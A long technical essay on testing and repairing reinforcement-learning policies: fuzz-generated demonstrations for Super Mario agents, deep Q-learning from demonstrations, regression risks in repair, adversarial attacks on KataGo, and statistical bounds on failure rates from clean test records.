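For the remaining quarter, it uses crossover. It picks a random step, say 120, and joins the first 120 actions of one parent to the actions after step 120 of a second parent. If Mario has got further by step 120 in one parent than in the other, the second parent's jumps will come at the wrong places.

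Mutations have a similar problem. Inserting five actions at step 50 delays every later button press by five steps. At 10 units per step, Mario then takes each of those jumps 50 units too far along, and many of these runs presumably end in a pit. A mutation near the end of the level disrupts fewer jumps, so I expect successful runs to vary more there than near the start, though neither Graz paper reports this.

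The fitness score decides which sequences become parents:

F = 2c + 1.5r⁺ + (1 − r⁻).

Here c is the number of states that the run visited and no earlier generation did, r⁺ is the positive reward it collected, and r⁻ is the size of its negative reward. The program divides each by the highest value in the current generation, so all three lie between 0 and 1. (The formula for c as printed has its set difference the wrong way round and would count old states that the run missed, but the researchers describe the term as the number of newly visited states.)

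The weights favour exploration so strongly that a failed run can outscore a successful one. A run that finishes the level (r⁺ = 1) but finds few new states (c = 0.2) scores 2.4 when r⁻ = 0.5. With the same r⁻, a run that dies halfway (r⁺ = 0.5) scores 3.25 if it found the most new states in its generation. Failed runs can therefore be parents, and their descendants may reach the goal by an unusual route.

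In 2022 Tappler and colleagues used the fuzzed runs as a benchmark for agents' scores and kept only the fittest run from each of 50 generations. For training, they doubled the population from 50 to 100 and kept every successful run from all 50 generations. This required 5,000 episodes of play per level, which took about 50 minutes on the third level.

Keeping only successful sequences also makes the demonstrations agree where the wrong action is fatal. If running at some point kills the agent, every sequence in which it runs there is discarded, so it jumps in all the remaining demonstrations. On flat ground the demonstrations may differ at random, but the choice usually matters less there.

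### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, extended deep Q-learning so that an agent can also learn from recorded example runs. The program first trains the network on the demonstrations alone, before the agent starts to play. Once play begins, it trains the network on both the agent's own experiences and the demonstrations, which it never discards.

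Tappler and colleagues keep the demonstrations permanently in an expert buffer and the agent's own recent steps in an ordinary replay buffer. Each correction uses 32 experiences, 16 from each buffer. Hester and colleagues instead draw experiences more often when the network's estimates for them are far off, and they give demonstrations extra priority. A fixed share is simpler and lets Tappler's group control the mixture during a repair.

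The network minimises a sum of four losses:

J = J₁ + λ₁Jₙ + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2.

J₁ is the ordinary Q-learning error, the squared gap between the network's estimate and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Jₙ is the same error calculated over n steps, with the target

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a).

Both groups use n = 10. In the invented level, Mario misses his last chance to jump at step 207 and dies around step 215. With J₁ alone, the penalty for dying moves back one step at a time over many updates, whereas a ten-step target can carry it to the missed jump in one update. J_L2 penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise a small set of demonstrations.

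J_E, the margin loss, is what makes the policy imitate the demonstrations. Let a_E stand for the demonstrated action, and let m(a) be zero for that action and a fixed margin for any other. Then

J_E = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

with the maximum taken over all available actions. Hester and colleagues set the margin to 0.8. Say the network values running at 1.5 and jumping at 1.3 at the edge of a pit, and the demonstration jumps. The loss is then (1.5 + 0.8) − 1.3 = 1.0. It falls to zero once the network values jumping at least 0.8 higher than running.

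Hester and colleagues added the margin loss because a demonstration contains only one action per state. The data can't correct the network's values for the other actions, which may be far too high by accident. Because the Bellman equation takes the maximum over all actions, it would spread such a value to earlier states. The margin loss holds the values of untried actions below that of the demonstrated one. Removing either this term or the n-step term lowered performance in both of the Atari games where they tried this. Two earlier methods that put demonstrations into the replay buffer without a margin loss also did worse in both games.

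The cost is that the margin distorts values where two actions are equally good. On flat ground, the Q-learning terms pull the values of running and jumping together if the data contain both, while the margin loss pushes them apart. The weight λ₂ decides how far imitation wins. In the Graz experiments a steady reward of 0.1 per step adds up to a discounted return of at most 2, so a margin of 0.8 would be large. (Tappler and colleagues don't report theirs.)

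The researchers first used the method to train new agents. Each trained for 15,000 episodes, compared with 20,000 for agents without demonstrations, because fuzzing had already used 5,000. The ordinary agents also had an n-step loss, so that both kinds would learn equally from their experience. The demonstrations made little difference on the first and fourth levels. On the second and third, ordinary agents hardly progressed, while agents with demonstrations learned to play successfully. The fuzz demonstrations, which took no human effort, were nearly as good as human ones. When one of the researchers recorded 50 successful runs on each level, agents trained on those runs scored slightly higher on three levels and learned faster on the third level.

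### The repair algorithm

Repair starts from a trained policy instead of a random network. It also takes as input the fuzz demonstrations, a distance Δ and a set of repair states, which are the states where testing found unsafe behaviour.

Lines 1 to 5 of the algorithm collect the training data. For every step of every demonstration, the algorithm keeps the state, action and reward if the state lies within Δ of at least one repair state. Tappler and colleagues call these the repair experiences. If too few lie near some repair state, they suggest searching the environment again for more.

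Line 6 puts the repair experiences into the expert buffer and empties the ordinary one. In lines 7 to 10, the unrepaired policy plays until it refills the ordinary buffer.

Lines 11 to 14 are the pre-training. At correction i out of N, the share of demonstrations is

r = 0.5 × i / N,

and the program rounds up to a whole number of experiences. With N = 200,000, a batch of 32 contains 4 demonstration steps after 50,000 corrections, 8 after 100,000 and 16 at the end. The rest come from the old policy's runs. This differs from the pre-training of Hester and colleagues, which uses demonstrations only. The gradual increase avoids a sudden change in the data, which could overwrite what the network already knows.

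In line 15, the agent resumes playing the game for 5,000 episodes and learns from equal shares of repair experiences and new play. Line 16 returns the repaired policy. The researchers then run the safety tests again. If any fail, they repeat the procedure with both the old and new repair states.

The old policy's runs also include failures, which the demonstrations lack. If the policy always runs into a pit, its buffer contains the fatal action and the penalty that follows, while the expert buffer contains the jump and its reward. The network therefore gets evidence about both actions at the same place. But the margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so nothing in the algorithm directly constrains the policy to keep its old actions elsewhere.

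Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) protect old behaviour more directly in *AeroRSI*, which repairs policies for drones that follow written instructions. They collect states from successful flights in which the policy needs no correction, and train the new policy to choose the same actions in those states as the old one did.

### Choosing the distance Δ

For Mario, Tappler and colleagues measure distance by horizontal position alone. They set

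Δ = test length × average distance per step.

The repair experiences include the steps leading to the repair state and as many steps after it as the policy would need to pass the test.

In the invented level, a test lasts 40 steps and Mario moves 10 units per step, so Δ is 400 units. The pit is at x = 2,150, and the program keeps all demonstration steps between x = 1,750 and x = 2,550. If Mario moved 2.5 units per step, the pit would be at x = 537.5 and Δ would be 100 units, so the window would run from x = 437.5 to x = 637.5. Both windows cover steps 175 to 255 at the policy's pace.

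A window this wide removes the need to find the exact step where the policy went wrong. The deaths occur around step 215, and the last chance to jump, at step 207, is well inside the window. But a mistake more than 40 steps before the death would fall outside it. Wu and colleagues allow for early mistakes by saving states at exponentially increasing distances before the end of a failed flight. The states closest to the end cover the turn into an obstacle, and those further back cover the earlier turn into a dead end.

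By the same arithmetic, a gap in the tests can become a gap in the training data. Suppose an agent fails all four tests in the invented level, at steps 40, 90, 150 and 260. The windows around these repair states cover steps 0 to 190 and 220 to 300. They leave out steps 190 to 220, which contain both the pit and the last chance to jump over it. The fuzz demonstrations include the jump, but the program filters it out because no failed test is close enough. The program omits a stretch whenever two neighbouring repair states are more than two test lengths apart. If the agent passes some of the tests, there are fewer repair states and the omitted stretches are longer.

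Selecting repair data by position also treats two states at x = 2,150 as identical even if Mario is on a high platform in one and on the ground in the other. If most demonstrations cross the pit from the platform but the policy arrives on the ground, the repair data contain few of the states in which the policy has to act there. Fuzzing produces varied demonstrations, which makes this mismatch less likely, but the repair algorithm doesn't check for it.

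It also does not check whether the policy can carry on after a demonstrated action. A demonstration shows only that its own sequence of actions reached the goal. The policy might copy a jump but mishandle the landing because it presses different buttons afterwards. To test this, Wu and colleagues return the drone to a state before the failure, try a candidate action, and let the current policy fly on from there. They accept the action only if the policy gets past the original failure and does so again when the flight is repeated. Over three rounds, the share of successful flights rose from 46.4 to 67.5 per cent. Imitating rule-based evasive manoeuvres without this check made the policy worse, but with the check they were its most useful training data.

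### Two rounds of repair on the third level

The third level is short but full of pits, and its suite has 31 test cases. Tappler and colleagues ran five independent repairs, each starting from the same ordinary deep Q-learning agent, which had trained on the level for 15,000 episodes. In the first round they set the weight of the margin loss to 0.1 instead of 1 to change the policy carefully. They also phased out random actions faster, since they expected a policy under repair to perform fairly well already.

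This round produced the agents that failed almost no tests but earned little reward, because they kept failing at one untested point. The researchers located that point from the length of the episodes, then added demonstrations near it to the repair experiences.

They don't report where the 31 boundary states are or how wide their windows were, so it isn't certain that the first round's data had the kind of hole described above. But they describe the change as extending the data to demonstrations near the failure, which fits that explanation.

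The failure may have existed before the repair. Wu and colleagues point out that an episode ends at its first failure, which hides any later ones. On the third level, ordinary agents died early and rarely got beyond the first few pits, so their behavior at later pits was mostly untested. By teaching the agents to survive the tested dangers, the first round may just have brought them to the next place they couldn't handle.

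Tappler and colleagues expected the second round to need a larger change to the policy, so besides adding demonstrations, they raised the margin-loss weight from 0.1 to 1 and the number of pre-training corrections from 200,000 to 500,000. Training then continued for another 5,000 episodes. The reward now rose above that of the agents trained from demonstrations from the start, and the share of failed tests stayed low.

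### Comparison with extended training

Repaired agents have trained for longer than the agent they started as, so some of their improvement might come from the extra practice alone. To check, the researchers gave the same base agent another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training, again in five separate runs, for a total of 30,000 episodes per run. This matches the total for the repaired agents after two rounds, which is 25,000 episodes of training plus 5,000 of fuzzing.

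Extended training improved neither the reward nor the test results on the third level. More of the same practice evidently doesn't help an agent that has got stuck this badly, at least within this budget. (Results on the fourth level and in a gridworld bear on whether repair introduces new failures.)

The budgets are equal in episodes but probably not in steps. On the third level, ordinary training took about 15,300 seconds for 20,000 episodes, or 0.8 seconds each. Training with demonstrations took about 20,200 seconds for 15,000 episodes, not counting preparation, or 1.3 seconds each. On the first level, where both kinds of agent learned well, the times per episode were almost the same, so the difference on the third level is mostly due to ordinary agents dying early, which gives them less practice per episode.

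The repaired agents also had 700,000 pre-training corrections, which the budget excludes because they involve no play, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of these corrections. The practical case for repair still holds, since 200,000 corrections took only about 26 minutes.

The claim that repaired agents overtook those trained from demonstrations needs a similar qualification, because the repaired agents had 30,000 episodes and the agents trained from demonstrations had 20,000 in total, including fuzzing. Tappler and colleagues expect that the agents trained from demonstrations would also have scored higher with more training.

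### Which change fixed the failure

The second round added demonstrations near the failure point to the repair experiences, gave the margin loss ten times as much weight, and used 2.5 times as many corrections in pre-training. Together, the last two changes gave imitation roughly 25 times its previous total weight during pre-training. The agents also started from a better policy and trained for another 5,000 episodes.

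Any of these could have raised the reward. Stronger imitation at the other pits may have taught the network to recognise pits in general, including the one at the failure point, or the agents may have needed more training. Tappler and colleagues use the second round as evidence for a different claim, that additional training with fuzz demonstrations improves performance. If that explains the higher reward, it may not matter much where in the level the demonstrations come from.

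I still think the added demonstrations probably contributed. The agents had not learned to get past the failure point by the end of the first round, which included 5,000 episodes of play. If the data contained no successful crossing, copying the same data more strongly would have been an indirect way to learn one. But I'm inferring this from how the method works, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the demonstrations.

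Two more sets of runs would largely settle the question, one with the second round's settings but without the added demonstrations, and the other with the demonstrations but the first round's settings. At the speeds reported for this level, a run should take two to three hours, so five runs of each would need little more than a day of computing. The code and data are public, so others could do this. The accompanying statement on the ICSE (2024) conference website gives 12 hours to three days for individual Mario experiments, which helps explain why there were only five runs of each kind.

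All five repairs also began with the same agent, so they show how much the result varies across repeated repairs, but not whether the repair would work for another agent that fails elsewhere for different reasons.

### Evidence from a controlled comparison

In a later experiment with simulated household robots, *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted and untargeted data directly. The researchers sorted a policy's failures into recurring types and had a language model write one recovery program for each. The programs took over from states in which the policy had failed, or from slightly earlier ones. The successful recoveries formed the targeted set, which made up half of the training data, as in the Graz repairs. The original demonstrations made up the other half.

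On a task that involved picking up rubbish, the original policy achieved 63 per cent of the goal conditions on average. Training on recoveries raised this to 84 per cent, while training on about the same amount of additional data from ordinary successful runs raised it only to 64 per cent. This comparison, which the Mario experiment lacks, suggests that where the data come from matters more than the amount.

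This result comes from one task, though, with 40 test episodes per policy. The policy fully completed the task in 42.5 per cent of episodes before the additional training, 58 per cent after training with targeted data and 35 per cent after training with untargeted data. The gain from targeted data is about six more successes in 40 attempts, which could be chance. The robots' data also started from the policy's own failure states, whereas a fuzz demonstration only passes through the same part of the level.

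Targeted data can also do harm. When Qi and colleagues had a separate program written for each failure, the policy's score fell from 63 to 27 per cent. They attribute the drop to inconsistency, because a robot with many joints can recover from similar situations in many ways, which left the policy with no clear pattern to learn. Inconsistency is less of a risk in Mario, which has only two actions. But fuzz demonstrations contain many arbitrary choices on flat ground, and a margin-loss weight of 1 pushes the policy to imitate those too. The rise in reward suggests that imitating them did no serious damage on the third level.

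### Practice without demonstrations

Extended training always began at the start of the level, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the agents needed demonstrations or only more practice near the failure point. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried such practice without demonstrations in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. Their program looks for states in which a policy does worse than in a harder version of the same situation, for example one with an additional obstacle. Some training episodes then start in these states, and the policy must find a better action by trial and error.

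The number of problem states fell clearly in two of the six simulated tasks and slightly in two others, while results in the remaining two were mixed. The researchers warn that a policy can forget how to handle the normal start if it trains too often from problem states, and may overfit if there are only a few of them. They therefore started at most half of the episodes from problem states, and at most 35 per cent in a task with few such states. A Mario level with a single failure point would be an extreme case of having few.

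For the pit at step 215, Eniser and colleagues' approach would start some episodes at, for example, step 195. With only two actions, an agent might soon discover the jump without a demonstration. Demonstrations should help more where success takes a long, precise sequence of actions that random exploration is unlikely to find. Tappler and colleagues say the third level requires tight manoeuvres, but they didn't compare repair with practice from nearby starting states.

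### The test that the suite still lacks

Tappler and colleagues added the failure point to the training data but don't report adding a test case there, so the fail rate that stayed low in the second round still covers only the original 31 tests. The evidence that the agents now get past the failure point is the reward, which depends mainly on how far Mario travels. A large rise in reward would be hard to explain if the agents still died there in every episode. But the reward doesn't show how often they still die there, or how they cope if they arrive at an unusual speed or height.

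A tester could answer part of this by adding a test at the last point where the death was avoidable. In the invented level, the test would play a successful sequence up to step 207 and then let the policy take over. The tester would need to look at its result separately, because an average over the suite could hide it. If a policy passed all 31 original tests and failed the new one every time, the suite's fail frequency would be only 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

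## Whether a repair closes the gap or moves it

A test at step 207 would show only whether the repaired policy can make the jump from one particular state. The repair has closed the gap only if the policy succeeds at the failure point and in the states around it, the suite contains tests that put it in those states, and the policy still succeeds everywhere it used to.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, write the last condition as a constraint. Let S(π) be the set of starting states from which a policy π completes its task. A repair should find a policy π′ that succeeds from as many of the other states as possible, subject to

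S(π) ⊆ S(π′).

The original policy satisfies this constraint, so the problem always has a solution, but that solution may repair nothing. Lu and colleagues give the example of a care robot that can reach its patient from everywhere except the kitchen. After a repair, it can handle the kitchen but drives dangerously in the bedroom. The Graz group also wants to avoid new failures, but its algorithm has no such constraint.

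A repair also changes the gap, because the gap depends on which states the policy reaches. Once Mario gets past the pit at step 215 in the invented level, he regularly plays through steps 220 to 260, which no test covers and the old policy rarely reached. A successful repair can therefore enlarge the gap. It can also remove a failure by teaching the policy to avoid the state where it failed. If the policy learns to cross the pit on a platform, it no longer reaches the edge on the ground, and it may still be unable to jump from there.

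### Turning a failure into tests

Suppose the tester has recorded an episode in which Mario runs into the pit, and a search backwards from the death finds a way out at step 207. The first 207 actions of the recording then form a test case, and shorter prefixes form others. In the invented level the deaths occur between steps 212 and 218, so a 40-step test has to start at step 178 or later to catch all of them. The tester might use prefixes of 180, 190, 200 and 207 actions.

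Each test also needs a safe continuation, because otherwise a failure wouldn't show that the policy is at fault. In a deterministic game, one search from step 207 is enough for all four tests, because an agent at step 180 could follow the recording to step 207 and then take the safe route the search found. The search should continue to the goal, since a jump that clears the pit may land Mario in front of an enemy he can't avoid.

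Where such a search is impractical, a second policy can supply the continuation, as in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. The testing method that Eniser and colleagues build on needs neither a search nor a second policy. Any solution to a harder version of a situation also works in the easier one, so if the policy stays safe in the harder version but crashes in the easier one, its safe run proves that the crash was avoidable.

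One recording shows only one way of arriving at the pit, so the tester should take prefixes from several failed episodes in which Mario reaches the edge at different heights and speeds. After the repair, the tester should add prefixes from the new policy's own runs, because the new policy may arrive in states that the old one never reached.

### Holding tests back from the repair data

If a repair trains the policy on the same states the tests start from, the policy may pass only because it has memorised those states. The tester should therefore set some tests aside before the repair and not use them to choose training data or decide when to stop training.

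The Graz procedure does not reserve separate tests for evaluating a repair. It uses a failed test to identify a repair state, trains the policy on demonstrations near that state, and then evaluates the policy on the same test. Some demonstrations may contain the test's exact starting state, because they all derive from the reference trace. A demonstration that first changes after step 150 is identical to the trace up to that point. The near-zero failure rate on the third level is therefore weaker evidence about new situations than it appears.

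Holding back whole demonstrations would only partly solve this, because two demonstrations can share their first 200 actions. It would be better to compare the states at the edge of the pit and test on the approaches that have no close match in the repair data. The tests should still use the same pit, since a policy trained on no successful crossings can't be expected to make one.

Each round of repair also uses up some of the held-back tests. Once the tester adds demonstrations because a held-back test failed, that test has influenced the training, so the next round needs a new one.

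Eniser and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their program generates a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states and retests the policy on it after every 2 per cent of training. Both the extra starting points for training and the final count of problem states come from this pool. The clear improvements in Lunar Lander and a motorway driving task therefore show better behaviour in states the policy could train from, but not necessarily elsewhere.

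The frequent retesting catches pool states that begin to fail during training, and a state that fails repeatedly becomes a more likely starting point. But training from problem states produced high-reward policies slightly less often than ordinary training did. At a driving intersection, it also left policies in one reward range with more problem states than ordinary training did.

### New failures on the fourth level

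On Mario's fourth level, the base agent already earned a good reward, so only its safety needed repair. The first round of retraining on demonstrations made safety worse. Tappler and colleagues found that the retrained agents passed most of the tests the base agent had failed, but they failed others and their rewards became unstable. They attribute this to a large change in the policy. Extended training could also reduce safety on this level, despite the penalty for dying, so new failures are a risk of retraining in general, not just retraining on demonstrations.

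The second round fixed most of the failures, but one test still failed in three of the five runs. Even if that test failed every time in those three runs, it would add less than 4 percentage points to the average failure rate across all five, because the suite has 16 tests. The average can therefore be low even though three of the five agents still couldn't reliably handle a known danger.

The first round may have caused new failures because the algorithm takes repair states only from failed tests. A danger that the base agent handled well contributes no demonstrations unless it lies close to one that the agent failed. The agent retains its ability to handle such a danger mainly through the old policy's recorded runs, which new play gradually pushes out of the buffer.

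For the second round, the algorithm combines the old repair states with the new ones. It refills the expert buffer from scratch each round, so if it used only the new states, it would lose the examples behind the first fixes. The same weights determine the policy's behaviour in every state, and a network often loses an earlier skill while learning another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the first round fixes tests 3 and 7 but breaks test 11. A second round with demonstrations only for test 11 might break tests 3 and 7 again, and later rounds could keep undoing earlier repairs.

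A variant would treat all 16 boundary states as repair states from the start. This would give the passed tests some protection in the first round but leave a smaller share of the training data for the failures. Tappler and colleagues don't report trying it.

### Conflicting figures for the lava gridworld

Tappler and colleagues also repaired the agent in the lava gridworld. They give its failure rate before the repair as 0.16 in the text, but the axis of their chart ends at 0.03, so the two disagree. According to the text, the rate averaged 0.0062 after the repair, whereas extended training did not reduce the failure rate.

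A starting value of 0.016 would fit, so the 0.16 plausibly has a misplaced decimal point. The text also calls a standard deviation of 0.013 after extended training exceptionally high, which makes more sense next to 0.016 than next to 0.16. With 5,000 tests, a starting value of 0.16 would mean that failures fell from 800 to 31, a factor of about 26, while 0.016 would mean that they fell from 80 to 31, a factor of 2.6. The misplaced decimal point is only an inference, but the researchers have published their raw results, which should settle the question.

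Either figure would be an improvement, and the repaired agent also reached the goal in fewer steps. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and this was the only gridworld where a repair was tried.

### Retraining on recorded crashes

For each of the six search methods in their benchmark, Kang and colleagues continued training their BipedalWalker agent on crashes the method had found in 12 hours. They then ran each retrained agent from 1,000 random starting configurations that they had held back from training. The original agent had failed from 16 of these.

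Each set of training data contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 ordinary steps from the agent's original training. Crash steps had ten times the weight, so they made up slightly more than half of the steps drawn. Unlike fuzz demonstrations, these data show what went wrong but not a successful alternative in the same situation.

The table gives the change in the number of crashes that the same method found in another 12 hours, the change in the number that random testing found, and the results on the held-back configurations. In the last two columns, the paper's regression rate is assumed to be a share of all 1,000 configurations.

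| Source of crash data | Same method | Random testing | Held-back failures (16 before) | Old failures fixed | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 26 | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| Diffusion model | −14% | +28% | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% | 19 | 12 | 15 |

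Every repair fixed most of the old failures and introduced about as many new ones. The SeqDivFuzz repair, the clearest case, fixed 14 failures and added 14. A tester who reran only the 16 known failures would have called all six repairs successful.

The totals are too small to show which repairs helped overall. Even the worst result was 20 new failures against 10 fixed, and 30 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. If the agent or the simulator behaves randomly, some configurations would also switch between passing and failing across two runs of the same agent, so a second run of the unrepaired agent would be a useful control.

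The figures for random testing rest on far more tests, since this method ran over 400,000 of them in the main benchmark. If it ran a similar number here, three of the repairs reduced the general failure rate and three increased it. Retraining on crashes from quality-diversity search looks best if that same search judges the result, with 42 per cent fewer crashes, yet random testing then found 15 per cent more. The agent seems to have improved on the kind of crash this search finds and got worse elsewhere. (The paper's text names the diffusion model among the sources that may worsen overall performance and leaves out quality-diversity search, while its held-back results point the other way for both.)

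Only retraining on the SeqDivFuzz crashes reduced the crash counts of all six methods, by 2 to 80 per cent. Kang and colleagues suggest that SeqDivFuzz filters out repetitive crashes, leaving better training data. They attribute the poor results with CureFuzz to very abnormal crashes, and recommend filtering out extreme cases and checking for regressions throughout a repair. They retrained only one agent on one task, so it is unclear whether the same sources would do well for other agents or tasks.

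### Rejecting changes that break something

Lu and colleagues enforce their constraint during the repair. They divide the starting states into small regions and use a verifier, a program that can prove a policy succeeds from every state in a region. Their method then makes small random changes to the network's weights. It rejects a change if the policy then fails from a sampled state in a protected region, and it runs the verifier again at the end.

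The method repaired 81.4 per cent of the failing regions for a simulated underwater vehicle and 23.5 per cent for Mountain Car, without losing the proof for any region that had one. When the researchers removed the safeguard that protects these proofs, the repair lost them for 9 regions on the vehicle task and 29 on Mountain Car. It was also much faster, taking 27 seconds instead of 1,560 for the vehicle, and fixed more regions on Mountain Car.

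Lu and colleagues also tried two methods that learn from successful runs, as the Graz repair does. Neither lost any of the regions proven safe for the underwater vehicle, but on Mountain Car they lost 89 and 91 per cent of them. However, the Mountain Car training data came from only two successful runs, and a region that lost its proof may still be safe, because the verifier can't always prove that a safe region is safe.

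These policies are tiny networks with two hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons, and the researchers know the equations that govern the vehicle and the car. Even so, verification took an average of 6 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 minutes for the car. Such a proof is hardly realistic for a network that plays Mario from screen images. A tester could still adapt the safeguard by running the whole suite every few thousand corrections and returning to earlier weights if the policy fails a test it used to pass. This would probably have caught the new failures on the fourth level early, but it can't catch failures in states that no test covers.

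### Repairing a Go program against new opponents

If each repair causes failures elsewhere, testers may never finish. Go is a severe test of whether this happens, because researchers can train an opponent to look for a new weakness after every repair.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier research had produced an opponent that beats KataGo by capturing a large ring-shaped group of its stones, a trap that human novices can easily learn to avoid. This opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and more visits make it harder to beat.

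KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Later versions defended well against the original opponent, so Tseng and colleagues trained new opponents. One of them won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. At 65,536 visits it won 27 per cent, according to *Beyond the Board*, the group's own summary. The developer added positions from this opponent to the training, but another opponent won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. The two opponents had different training, so the rise from 27 to 56 per cent doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker.

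Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself, and then the opponent trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat the opponent it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The researchers think it kept beating earlier opponents because its training data still included games from every previous round. This supports the Graz group's decision to keep its earlier repair states.

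The final version was still vulnerable. The last opponent in the series beat it in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another opponent, which had never played the versions in between, was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defence and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits.

Both opponents still relied on rings, but they varied the ring's size and shape and the stones around and inside it, in ways that make little difference to a human defender. So the repairs had removed particular forms of the weakness without teaching KataGo the general principle, much as a Mario agent might learn to clear each pit it has practised and still fall into one that looks slightly different. One opponent found a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. That opponent won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

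In Mario, by contrast, nobody redesigns the level after each repair to exploit the policy's remaining mistakes. The win rate of an opponent trained to beat KataGo measures the worst case and is a poor guide to how often KataGo would lose to ordinary players. The Go results are therefore strong evidence against claims that a repaired policy has no failures left, but weaker evidence that repairs leave its total failure rate unchanged.

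### Whether repeated rounds can lower the total

The repairs helped somewhat even in Go. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy", and the group hopes to build a working defence on this. With a lot of search, the version that had gone through nine rounds was also harder to attack than the original. With little search, it was no safer. At 256 visits, the new opponent learned to beat it sooner than the original opponent had learned to beat the undefended program.

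Whether repeated rounds lower the total depends on how many failures each one fixes and adds. Suppose a round fixes a share f of the current failures Fₙ and introduces b new ones. Then

Fₙ₊₁ = (1 − f)Fₙ + b.

If each repair fixes a fraction f of the current failures and adds b new ones, and f and b stay the same, the total number of failures approaches b/f. Suppose a policy fails from 16 of 1,000 starting states and each repair fixes three quarters of the failures. If each repair also adds 4 new failures, the total falls from 16 to 8, then 6, then 5.5, and levels off at about 5.3. If each repair adds 13, as the CureFuzz repair did in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the total rises to about 17 and stays there.

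To improve beyond that point, later rounds must add fewer failures. Keeping the earlier repair data and rejecting changes that make the agent fail tests it had passed should both help. The second round on Mario's fourth level fixed far more failures than it added, but five repairs of one base agent don't establish how often this happens.

How often the policy reaches failing states in use also matters more than how many there are. If a repair removes a pit that ends 94 per cent of the episodes that reach it, but introduces a danger that kills Mario once in a thousand episodes, the policy is much safer, but the remaining failure is much harder to find by watching ordinary episodes.

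## What can be concluded about states never tested

A danger that kills Mario in one episode in a thousand has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of causing no deaths in 1,000 ordinary episodes. Even so, 1,000 episodes without a death limit how common deaths can be, including deaths in untested states.

### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

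p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.3 per cent. A policy that fails more often than that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists how many trials without a failure are needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand risk of death per episode at that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a death.

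Many safety tests of language models are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model giving harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand has a 73 per cent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 test prompts. Even on the largest of the eight suites it reviews, which has 2,100 prompts, a clean result only lowers the bound to 0.14 per cent.

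The bound covers only failures the tester would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on its report of none. In Mario, 1,000 episodes without a death do not bound how often the agent gets stuck.

The episodes also have to be independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will be used. An episode of 300 steps counts as one trial, not 300, because each step depends on the one before. If the game and the policy are both deterministic and the start never varies, 1,000 episodes will be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

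### The chance of meeting something new

The Good-Turing estimate shows how much of what happens in use the tester has already seen, which the 3/n bound does not. The tester sorts the n runs into kinds and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, f₁. The chance that the next run is of a new kind is roughly f₁/n.

To see why, suppose a tester has seen all but one of the n runs. The remaining run is of a new kind only if no other run is of the same kind, which is true of f₁ of the n runs. If a tester watches 5,000 episodes, sorts them by Mario's height and speed at the edge of the pit and the positions of nearby enemies, and finds 40 combinations that occur only once, the estimate is 40/5,000, or 0.8 per cent.

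Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied to software testing a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method treats each test input as a captured animal and the path it takes through the program as the animal's species. Böhme uses the chance of discovering a new species as an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when no earlier input has.

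This bound holds only if an undiscovered bug shows up as something new. A policy can fail in a kind of state where it has succeeded before, especially if the tester's categories are broad, so f₁/n alone doesn't limit the failure rate of a Mario agent. It is more useful alongside the other bound, which puts the failure rate at no more than about 0.06 per cent if all 5,000 episodes were clean. Since about 0.8 per cent of episodes should be of an unseen kind, the policy can fail in at most about 7.5 per cent of those on average. It may still fail every time in one particular unseen kind.

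A single episode passes through many states, so it can change the estimate sharply if the tester counts kinds of state instead of kinds of episode. Suppose the next episode takes an upper route that no earlier one took and enters 60 new kinds of state. That episode alone raises f₁ from 40 to 100 and the estimate from 0.8 to 2 per cent. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that with this count f₁/n estimates the expected number of new kinds per run, which can exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one kind seen only once. In the Mario example, that number rises from 40 to 41 at most.

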